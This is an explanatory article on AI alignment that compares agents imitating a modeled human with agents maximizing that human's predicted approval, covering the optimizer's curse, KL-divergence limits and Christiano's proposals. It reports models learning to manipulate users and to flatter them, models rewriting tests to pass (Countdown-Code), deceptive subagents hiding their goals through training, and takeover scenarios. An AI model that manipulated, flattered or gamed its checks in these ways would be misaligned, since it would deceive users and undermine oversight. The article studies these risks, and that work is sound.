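# Imitating a modeled human versus optimizing against a modeled human's approval

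## Predicting what a person would do, and predicting what a person would approve

An AI system that acts for people needs a standard for choosing its actions, and for most tasks nobody can write that standard down as a formula. Developers usually train the system on human judgment instead, by having a person demonstrate the task or rate the system's attempts. A *human model* is a learned predictor of a person that the system consults in place of that person.

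A model of a person can predict both what the person would do in a situation and how highly they would rate a given action. An agent that does what the model predicts the person would do can behave very differently from one that searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, even if both use the same model and it is almost always right. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long disagreed about which of the two to build and how hard an agent can safely search for a high rating.

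### Why anyone replaces the live judge

The most obvious reason to have a model predict human approval is cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which developers train chat models on people's comparisons of answers, requires a great many comparisons, and developers have to pay people to make them. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that expense led to a large research area in which language models judge answers in place of people. Developers also now run too many language-model agents, which work through long tasks with software tools, for people to grade every run. The usual solution, as *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes it, is a second model that reads the record of a run and predicts whether the agent succeeded.

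*Approval directed agents*, an essay by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a more ambitious reason for predicting approval. If a system makes billions of small decisions a second, no person can rate them all. But a model can estimate how a person would rate each one after hours of thought, or with help from many assistants and powerful computers. The person never does the rating, so one person can oversee many agents at once.

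An agent scored on a person's approval can raise its score by doing anything that pleases that person, including flattery and deceit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, which made the problem harder to notice. A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention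 to short-term feedback.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) considers having a person score each proposed action before the agent takes it. The action then cannot corrupt its own score, but the paper treats the scheme as impractical. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano saw a further problem: a system that searches for high scores may find proposals that distort the judge's thinking just by being displayed.

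Rewarding a system for a model's predictions of a person's responses, instead of the responses themselves, can remove its incentive to manipulate that person. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts. If its reward is the number of clicks, it has a reason to make users more emotional, since emotional users may be easier to predict. If its reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, it gains nothing by changing the real user's opinions. The paper notes that the model must predict what the *original* user would click, ignoring how earlier posts changed that user. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly train click predictors on past behavior, which already contains the effects of influence, so the recommender may still adapt to the ways users can be swayed.

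Even if the condition holds, an agent judged by a model of a person still has an incentive to exploit errors in that model. It gains nothing by deceiving the person, but an action that the model wrongly rates highly raises its score as much as a real success would.

### Two ways to use the model

The first use needs P(action | situation), the probability that the person would take a given action in a given situation, for every available action. The agent then picks one action at random according to these probabilities. Such an agent is an *imitator*, which Christiano's *Against mimicry* calls a "copycat". *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that object recognition systems already copy human labelers and translation systems copy human translators, though their builders seldom describe the work that way.

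For the second use, Christiano's recipe is to estimate the rating the person would give each action after considering it at length, and then "Take the action with the highest expected rating." An agent that does this with a human model is an *approval maximizer*. It ignores how likely the person would be to take each action, so it can choose one that no human would ever think of. This allows it to outdo the person, but also to go wrong in ways the person never would.

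Real systems can mix the two. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a language model to write what a particular user would write next. The finished simulator imitates the user, but its training optimizes for high scores from a judge model, which rewards output it finds hard to tell from the real user's.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggested using human ratings to train systems too weak to fool anyone, and imitation to train systems strong enough to copy a person well. Neither method suits a system that can manipulate people but still cannot imitate them, and he thought practical systems might well be like that.

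### What selection does to errors

Models of people make errors that a good average score can hide. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could fill in personality questionnaires as specific individuals would. GPT-4 did best, though with limited success. In many configurations, the answers stayed close to what one would guess for people in general, yet the average error was still low. The study warns against treating low average error as evidence that a model has captured the individual.

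Errors in the predicted ratings don't affect an imitator, because it never uses them. If the model wrongly gives a dreadful action the highest rating, the imitator still takes that action only as often as the person would. An imitator is vulnerable to errors in the predicted probabilities, but the harm is proportional to the size of the error: if the model mistakenly puts one part in a thousand of the probability on a bad action, the imitator takes that action once in a thousand choices. An approval maximizer uses only the ratings and picks from the very top of the list. Overestimated actions rise to the top, where they can be chosen, while underestimated ones sink and are never discovered.

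This happens even if the ratings are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis. Its simplest case, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options whose true value is zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation one. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, even though that option's true value is zero. The overestimate grows slowly as the number of options increases. The expected maximum of N such draws is at most the square root of 2 ln N, a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses. This bound is 3.7 for a thousand options and 5.3 for a million.

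Noise of this kind makes results disappointing but not disastrous. In Smith and Winkler's case, the chosen option is no worse than the others, but it falls short of its estimate. When options really differ, choosing by noisy scores still helps. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) models systems that try several changes and keep the one that measures best. Under its assumptions, the winner's expected lead over the average is partly real and partly illusory. If half the spread in measured scores comes from real differences, half the lead is real. Under this model, a maximizer should expect worse results than its scores indicate but still choose the highest-scoring option.

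The picture fails when the model greatly overestimates options that are rare in the training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the benefit of a treatment rises linearly with the dose, peaks at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line from the origin, fitted to unlimited data on random doses, has a root-mean-square error of only about 6% of the peak benefit. But the line keeps rising, so an optimizer picks the maximum dose, where the model predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the actual benefit is zero. Checking the choice against a second model fitted to separate data does not help, because the second model is the same line.

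Bastani and colleagues also simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities to raise employment, and set it up so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which scores the chosen assignment with a predictive model, still estimated gains of around 60%. Neither example involves a model of anyone's approval, but the mechanism carries over. A predictor can be accurate on the cases it was built from and worthless on the case an optimizer selects. Judges of AI agents also tend to score too high, because a judge that relies on an agent's account of its work will pass a failure that the agent describes well.

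### An example with three actions

To see exactly how the two agents differ, suppose a person can take three kinds of action. "Modeled approval" is the rating the human model predicts for an action, and "true value" is what the action is worth to the person, on the same arbitrary scale.

| Action | Probability that the person takes it | Modeled approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 5 | 5 |
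| Good | 0.099 | 8 | 8 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 10 | −100 |

The third row is an *exploit*, an action that the evaluator scores highly but the person would reject if they understood it. The evaluator is whatever supplies the score, which here is the human model. The model rates the other two rows perfectly. When actions are sampled from the person's own behavior, its ratings are correct 999 times in a thousand.

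The imitator's expected true value is 0.90 × 5 + 0.099 × 8 + 0.001 × (−100) = 4.5 + 0.792 − 0.1, or about 5.19. The exploit reduces this by only 0.1 because the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. The approval maximizer compares approval scores of 5, 8 and 10, so it takes the exploit every time and gets a true value of −100.

Making the exploit rarer helps the imitator but not the maximizer. If its probability is one in a billion, the imitator loses almost nothing to it, while the maximizer still finds it as long as the search covers it. Search is worth having when the highest rating is accurate. If we delete the exploit, or correct its rating to anything below 8, the maximizer takes the good action every time and gets 8, comfortably more than the imitator.

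*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a milder example of the same pattern. Two common outputs have true acceptability 0.9 and 0.6, while a "hack" with probability 0.02 has acceptability 0.4 but gets the highest reward by a narrow margin. Sampling gives an average acceptability of 0.743 and full optimization gives 0.4, even though reward and acceptability are positively correlated in the original distribution. The −100 in the table is a harsher assumption, and it affects the result. How bad the worst exploits are depends on the world and the evaluator, and can't be determined by arithmetic alone.

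### Measuring how hard an agent searches

Imitation and full maximization are the ends of a scale. An agent between them starts from a *base distribution*, usually the human or human-like probabilities over actions, and shifts toward actions with higher scores. *Optimization strength* is how far the agent shifts from the base distribution, and researchers measure it in three ways.

A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from what remains. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, or 100 times as likely when q is 1%.

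Another parameter is n, the number of draws in *best-of-n* sampling. The agent draws n actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. With n = 1 it is an imitator, and as n grows it approaches the maximizer, at least over actions the base distribution can produce.

The third is *KL divergence*, which applies to any method, including training. Experimenters often use it as the horizontal axis when they plot how reward models fail under optimization pressure. For an agent with action probabilities P and a base distribution B, it is the sum over actions of P(action) × ln [P(action) / B(action)]. This is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which the agent has made each action likelier, and it is measured in nats. An exact imitator scores 0. The approval maximizer in the example always takes an action that has a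 one-in-a-thousand chance under the base distribution, so it scores ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. Sampling from the top fraction q gives ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats when q is 1%.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper gives the example of a fair coin where heads scores higher. However many times the agent tosses the coin, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when each possible output is improbable and n is not too large. The three-action example has too few outputs for each to be improbable, so the formula fits it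 poorly. At n = 100, the true divergence is 2.4 nats and the bound is 3.6.

KL divergence depends heavily on the order of the two distributions. Unless the text says otherwise, it is measured here for the agent relative to the base distribution, averaging over the agent's actions. When the average is over the base distribution's actions instead, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the bound for best-of-n as n − 1 − ln n, which is about 94 nats at n = 100. For the approval maximizer, this reversed divergence is infinite, because the agent never does the things the person nearly always does.

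### Four positions and the question between them

Four broad answers to the problem have defenders.

- Imitate: do what the human model predicts the person would do, and leave the ratings out of it.
- Seek approval of each action: search for the action that an overseer would rate highest on reflection, as Christiano's approval-directed agents do, and put the effort into making the overseer hard to fool.
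- Select mildly: prefer higher-scoring actions, but stay among those a human might plausibly take.
- Rely on something other than limits on search, for instance an evaluator that marks down actions unlike those it learned from, which is the approach of *From Curiosity to Caution*.

They disagree about whether limiting optimization strength is the main thing that keeps an evaluator safe from exploitation. The table shows why the answer is not obvious. An agent can avoid the −100 by searching less, but it then gets something nearer 5 than 8. Alternatively, someone can correct a single wrong number in the third column, and then the strongest search gives the best result. Correcting the number is plainly better if someone knows which one is wrong. Limiting search is for cases where no one knows, and its value depends on how many numbers are wrong, how bad the corresponding actions are, and whether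 a weaker search actually avoids those actions.

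## The case for imitating the modeled human

An imitator never searches for a high rating, so wrong ratings cannot mislead it. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano's safety argument is that the agent "never does anything you wouldn't do." It will not devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. He thought this ruled out most catastrophes in an unusually simple and robust way.

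No person is ever in an AI system's place, so Christiano imagines the user operating the system by remote control. The user pursues their own interests, but can only send the kinds of output that the system sends. If they know things that the system's sensors miss, the model predicts their behavior as well as it can from the sensor readings. Imitation also leaves room for ordinary AI methods. For example, a model can use a planning algorithm to predict which plan a person will follow.

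Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubts much of Christiano's research program but thought this part of it was new. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he grants that an exact imitation of a human would be exactly as trustworthy as that human, which is not true of an agent trained to maximize the same human's approval. Suppose someone asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether it solves the cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to emit cellphone signals. A search that only rewards passing the test does not penalize hidden extras, whereas an exact imitation of a programmer would add them only if the programmer would.

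The guarantee assumes that the imitation is exact. Yudkowsky asked how quickly it weakens as the imitation gets worse, and thought this depended on the kind of error. If the imitation is the same person but slightly less clever, little is lost. If all we know is that people can't tell the imitation from a human, we have no protection against harms people can't detect. He also expected exact imitation to be harder than outperforming the human, just as building a program that beats a historical Go master is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for the master's. Christiano replied that perfect imitation would solve the Rubik's Cube problem but wasn't plausible, and that his own approach did not rely on it.

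### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitators that fall short of perfection. They consider a highly advanced system trained by supervised learning, which adjusts a model until its predictions match recorded examples, in this case of human actions. They ask whether it would gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. Their basic argument has four premises:

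1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and let humanity die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

They conclude that such a system would very likely not cause extinction this way. Training pushes it to become indistinguishable from humans, which they consider a safe target, so they expect anyone who predicts a catastrophe to show that every step leading to it is plausible.

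The historical premise is true, but it is weaker support than it seems. People may have failed to take over the world only because they couldn't, and we don't know what they would do with powers that nobody has had. An imitator that copies human abilities as well as human choices won't have those powers either, but then it is safe because it is weak. That protection weakens if an operator runs thousands of copies at many times human speed. The premise about extinction is stronger, since anyone who accepted extinction would be accepting the deaths of their own family and friends. The argument does not cover lesser harms, such as the fraud that a good imitation of a fraudster would commit.

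### Would the model learn to imitate, or to plan?

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which describe some part of the model acquiring its own goal and taking over the model's output.

AI researcher David Krueger raised a safety concern about imitation in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Human decisions come partly from planning, so a model trained to predict them should learn something close to the human planning process. But it probably won't learn that process exactly, and a slightly wrong planner could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model infers the same process without the limit. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, "accomplish X" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations may therefore settle on the simpler idea, and the surest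 way to accomplish most things is to take control of everything first.

Their main reply is that the data rule this out, because no human has ever planned optimally in that sense. Someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell from a planner that takes over the world to make sure the paper is good. They also argue that a preference for simplicity counts against a model that behaves like a human in most contexts and like an optimal planner in a few special ones, because it is more complicated than a model that behaves like a human throughout. And if a slightly wrong explanation has a better one close by, they expect an advanced learner to find the better one.

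These replies are convincing when the learner's examples separate the two kinds of planner, but weaker when they don't. If every demonstrated task ends within an hour and offers no chance of gaining lasting power, a planner that looks an hour ahead and one that looks ahead forever could behave identically throughout training and differ only once the system is in use. A neural network might also learn to plan in general before it learns the limits on human planning, which would make it dangerous for part of its training.

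A commenter on Krueger's post suggested that a good enough discriminator, a model trained to tell the imitator from the human, would notice a plan that no human would make. Krueger answered that he did not expect such a discriminator to be ready in time, and that his worry was about the systems people would build in the coming decades. He was unsure how serious the problem was. He acknowledged in the post that errors in imitation may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the model to forms that do not plan.

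One way to handle unfamiliar situations is to let the imitator ask for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) analyze an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can hand decisions back to the human demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, they prove an upper limit on how likely it is under the imitator. The requests for help quickly become rarer.

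### Would a deceptive model survive training?

The deceptive alignment argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Applied to imitation, the argument concerns a network that contains a subagent, Cohen and Hutter's term for an agent with its own goal. The subagent works out that it is in training and that a poor prediction would lead the training process to change it. It therefore imitates humans faithfully until training is over, then pursues its goal. The training examples cannot expose the subagent, because it predicts them as well as an honest imitator would.

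Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the original paper concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score highly. They also make two objections of their own. One concerns what the subagent must believe to deceive anyone: that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that it will still exist after the next training step, and that its later outputs will affect the world. Training favors only what improves the next prediction, and for that the subagent only needs to understand a short computation that ends when the prediction comes out. The extra beliefs add complexity without making predictions more accurate.

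Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that training would gradually eliminate the subagent. Some part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the subagent only approves that part's answer. After each example, training slightly changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the human's actual action more probable. Since the subagent is no more useful than a constant "yes", they expect these changes to replace it or put it to better use. The subagent cannot steer the changes, because approving is the only choice that keeps the predictions accurate.

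Cohen and Hutter admit that this is "not a knockdown argument" and that it depends on how the network is built. The hard case is a subagent that shares all its parameters with the part that predicts the human. They think it would still decay, and compare it to a network that learns to recognize both the subjects of pictures and the artists of audio recordings, then gradually loses the second ability when training continues on pictures alone. The comparison is less reassuring if the two tasks need the same skills. People plan, so a model has to simulate planning to predict them, and training will preserve any planning ability that improves its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think it unlikely in an imitator, but do not show that it is impossible.

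Cohen and Hutter answer two of Yudkowsky's objections in a similar way. A good predictor must decide what to pay attention to, and Yudkowsky suggested that whatever makes those decisions might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to think they affect anything else. Yudkowsky also argued that a model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. The two agree with him, but note that a simulated plan for manufacturing computers doesn't produce any unless something carries it out by sending emails and spending money.

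Another objection, drawn from a short story by Gwern Branwen, is that a model of human text might continue text as if it were in a story about a superintelligent AI. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors can describe a fictional takeover but can't write a plan that would work in the real world, so a model that imitates them can't either.

Christiano objected that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and inserting a few well-timed "mistakes" to serve their own interests. He considered this possible rather than likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same hypothesis without the beings is simpler and explains the data equally well.

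### When the robot cannot do what the human does

Christiano's own objection to imitation was more practical. Machines can be better than people at many things and still be unable to copy them exactly. His example in *Against mimicry* is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to succeed, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

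We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does that, so under most natural measures of similarity, the robot that fails every time is the better imitation. For example, the person fails with probability 0.05, so the KL divergence of a robot that always fails relative to the person is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person has zero probability of doing so.

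A discriminator ranks the robots in a similar order. Suppose it has learned how the person and the robot behave, and it must pick out the robot's attempt when given one from each. It identifies every quick success as the person's and every slow success as the robot's, so it has to guess at random only when both fail.

| Robot's behavior | KL divergence from the human | How often the discriminator is wrong |
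|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the human (beyond the robot) | 0 | 50% |
| Always fails | 3.0 nats | 2.5% |
| Fails half the time, stacks slowly half the time | Infinite | 1.25% |
| Always stacks slowly | Infinite | 0% |

The trouble remains even when all the divergences in the table are finite, as they would be if the person stacked the blocks slowly once in a thousand attempts. Among the robots that can only fail or stack slowly, the one closest to the person keeps the person's 50 to 1 ratio of failures to slow successes, so it succeeds about 2% of the time.

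In an online discussion of Christiano's essay, Cohen answered that an imitator should approximate ideal prediction of the human. That means minimizing the divergence of the human relative to the imitator, the reverse of the order above. He accepted that too little data or a poor approximation could produce the failure Christiano described, but said the imitator would eventually learn to do everything the human does that it can learn. He thought that wanting more amounted to wishing for a system that solves the task outright and is also safe. If someone finds such a system, it will be better than imitation.

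Reversing the order doesn't help this robot. Because it never succeeds quickly, the reversed divergence is infinite whatever it does, and can't be used to rank its options. If the robot could occasionally succeed quickly by luck, it would score best by doing so as often as it could and failing the rest of the time. Slow successes wouldn't improve its score, because the person never produces them. Cohen's answer works better for a language model, which can physically produce any sentence a person can write. Unlike the robot's limits, which come from its body, the model's limits come from what it has learned, and more training can shift them.

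Christiano concluded that developers would have to fall back on maximization, for instance by having the robot maximize a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behavior. He thought this was sensible, but he wanted to avoid the dangers of maximization, so he also looked for ways to fix imitation.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano has the human make the task easier to imitate. Hugh, the human overseer, and Arthur, the AI system learning the task, each attempt it, and Eva, a second AI system, tries to tell which of them made each attempt. Hugh must always complete the task, but he tries to make Eva think that he is Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to make Eva think that he is Hugh.

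The scheme solves the problem in the blocks example. Eva quickly learns that only Hugh finishes in three seconds. Hugh responds by taking ten, so Arthur can now imitate him by succeeding slowly. Because Hugh no longer fails, Eva can now identify Arthur when he fails.

Christiano describes a subtler case in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Hugh, the human player in a video game, sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. Eva, who tries to tell the two apart, may adopt the rule that whoever collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy this rule will chase stars it can't get, and may finish with very few points even if it could have scored as highly as Hugh. Hugh can prevent this by examining Eva's rule and no longer collecting stars. To do so, he has to understand her model, or at least learn by trial and error which behavior identifies him as human.

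The game ends when one participant is stuck. If Eva is stuck, she can't tell Hugh from Arthur, and the training has succeeded. Otherwise, either Hugh can't complete the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh. Arthur learns only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of their abilities, which may be much weaker than the abilities of either. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. Hugh would need help from other AI systems to go further. This extension matters mainly for how useful imitation can become.

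Playing the game for every decision would take too much human effort, so the system usually just carries out the action Arthur proposes. Occasionally, it calls in Hugh before acting. Without seeing Arthur's proposal, Hugh studies the situation, consults Eva's model, and produces his own action. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is whose. She gets 1 and Arthur gets −1 if she is right, and the payoffs are reversed if she is wrong. Arthur always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming this check will happen.

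Christiano found the scheme reassuring because neither AI system aims at any result in the outside world. Only Hugh does, when he decides how to perform the task. Hugh is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so Eva will attribute any catastrophic action she can recognize to Arthur, which gives him a reason to avoid it. In *Imitation and justification*, Christiano adds that Hugh and Arthur could explain their actions. Eva could then give a low score to any complicated action that served no purpose a human would claim to have. He thought this version had most of the advantages of seeking approval, with minimal risk of an action that scores well in a way nobody wanted.

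### Optimizing against the discriminator

But Arthur is now searching for a high score from Eva, a learned evaluator. He chooses whichever action she is most likely to mistake for Hugh's. If her model has errors, his search can exploit them by finding an action that looks human to her but that Hugh would never take.

It still matters what Eva's score measures. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained in much the same way, with a "student" model in Arthur's role and a "teacher" model in Hugh's. The paper proves that the ideal discriminator's score for a response is ln [P(teacher gives it) / P(student gives it)], plus a constant. A response therefore scores badly if the student gives it often but the teacher almost never does. If the student matches the teacher exactly, the ratio is 1 for every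 response, so all scores are equal and the student has nothing left to gain. A predicted approval rating does not level off like this when the agent starts to behave like the human.

The scores level off only if the discriminator keeps up with the student. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its text. In one version, they trained a discriminator on the student's early output, froze it, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training ran for thousands of steps with no sign of this. The frozen discriminator's failure was easy to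 see, but training would also look stable if a student found something that fooled both the discriminator and the researchers.

A continually updated discriminator can forget what it learned earlier. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that switches from inventing answers to refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on the latest output gets no more examples of invented answers and may stop rating them as bad, at which point the student can return to them. Christiano had warned that Eva and Arthur could cycle through the same strategies in this way, with Eva losing every time, and suggested training her on all of Arthur's past strategies. Ma and colleagues similarly drew half of each training batch from earlier comparisons. With fresh examples alone, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance six times, meaning that it rated the student's responses above the teacher's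 more often than not. With the earlier comparisons included, this happened once.

Training against a discriminator has the block-stacking problem too. Ye and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which the student was too simple to copy all of the teacher's behavior. Ordinary supervised training spread the student's probability over everything the teacher did, while training against a discriminator concentrated it on the parts the student could reproduce well. They found that this produces better language models, since what a student can reproduce is usually worth having, but what the robot can reproduce is knocking over the blocks.

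### Copying bad demonstrations

Even a perfect imitator is only as good as the behavior it copies. If the demonstrators sometimes cheat or flatter, it will too. The problem may be small, because an imitator should cheat only as often as they do.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) measured what happens to a small amount of cheating. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model submits its answer in one file, and a second file tests that answer. Since the model can edit both files, it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which the filter couldn't remove because they had also passed.

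Models trained to imitate these attempts hardly ever cheated at first. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Several began to exploit the test within 100 steps, and two of the larger ones reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training. Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat under the same reward. The demonstrations also affected how the models cheated. One that had imitated o4-mini almost always rewrote the test, while one that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B was an exception, as its cheating rate stayed near zero even after it had imitated the cheats.

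As in the three-action example, a rare bad action did little harm until the model began optimizing for a score that rewarded that action. The result supports imitation as a final policy but counts against using an imitator as the starting point for further optimization.

Imitated cheating can also spread to situations that the demonstrations did not cover. The Alignment Forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that were trained on examples of gaming a score where the harm was minor, and became much more likely to game it where the harm was serious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on tests, and found some misaligned behavior outside programming. A human demonstrator might cheat on small things but not on large ones, and a model that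 sees only the small things may not learn where the person would stop.

Researchers disagree about how much of models' flattery comes from imitation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models at successive stages of training. The models were already significantly sycophantic after learning to predict text and copy example answers, which are both forms of imitation. Later training on human preferences often changed little. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes more of the flattery to optimization. It proves that optimizing for a learned reward increases flattery if flattering answers are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring answers. The two findings are compatible, since optimization can only amplify flattery that the model already produces. The evidence about text prediction alone is mixed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training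 Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one study found sycophancy in models trained only this way, but a later test on OpenAI's models of that kind did not reproduce the result.

How much an imitator flatters also depends on whom it imitates. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared personal advice from deployed AI models with advice from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit replies. The models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than the humans did, so an accurate imitator of those humans would have flattered users less than the deployed models did.

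## The case for choosing what the modeled human would approve

A robot that can only stack blocks slowly is a poor imitation of a person who stacks them quickly, but the person would still be glad to have the blocks stacked, and their rating of the robot can reflect that. An *approval-directed agent*, the design in Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after thinking at length. Christiano again calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh.

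Hugh rates actions, not results, so Arthur behaves differently from an agent with a goal of its own. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good. If Hugh would never see the point of a winning move, Arthur passes over it, whereas an agent with the goal of winning would play it. Christiano concludes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by either Arthur's ability to predict Hugh's rating or Hugh's ability to recognize a good move, whichever is weaker.

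This limit applies to each decision separately, which makes it less strict than it sounds. Hugh could rate the program's many small choices about which lines of play to examine, instead of its final move. If he would approve of each choice after hours of thought, the whole program may play much better than he does. Arthur can also advise Hugh on how to build a better overseer for Arthur's successor.

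The limit sets a maximum on how good Arthur's actions can be, but no minimum. Christiano writes that Arthur acts only if a decision "looks good to both Arthur and Hugh", but the procedure uses only Arthur's prediction of Hugh's opinion, not Arthur's own. If Arthur can tell that an action is harmful and that Hugh would rate it highly anyway, the procedure selects it. This happened in the three-action example, where the approval maximizer got −100.

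Christiano wants people to judge actions mainly because outcomes are much harder to judge. To say how good a possible future is, a person might have to think through billions of years of history and settle what they value. But according to *Abstract approval-direction*, Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows in order to rate Arthur's action. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes and Arthur must pick one. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given Arthur's evidence, so he doesn't need to know where it is.

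The same approach gives sensible answers in cases that worry safety researchers. Arthur might consider taking Hugh's brain apart to learn his preferences exactly, but it would easily predict that Hugh would disapprove. If Arthur is told to shut down, it will do so when Hugh would rate that higher, even if it believes it could do more good by staying on. These answers depend on Hugh knowing what Arthur knows. If Arthur has a relevant fact that Hugh would never discover, it may be able to predict exactly what mistake Hugh will make.

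Christiano also expects the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, an approval-directed agent would just do careless work until someone noticed, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. This argument is convincing when an error affects all the ratings in much the same way, but less so when Hugh badly overrates one unusual action, because a search for the highest rating will select that action. Christiano acknowledges that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them.

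### How the overseer should rate risk

Even an overseer who is never wrong can cause an accident by using the rating scale badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Driving is best unless the bridge is going to collapse, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for waiting, and he drives across.

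Hugh can prevent this by rating the decision on what Arthur knew, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing gets 1, waiting gets 0.9 and a collapse gets −100, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, and Arthur waits. Christiano recommends doing both. He adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then also ask when he only thinks he knows it.

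Someone also has to decide how long the imagined Hugh should think. More time lets him understand more, but very long reflection could change him. He might stop caring about the real world, or become convinced he was in a simulation. Christiano suggests a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, which is also easier to predict.

### Three meanings of "maximizing approval"

People use the phrase for at least three designs, which are open to different exploits.

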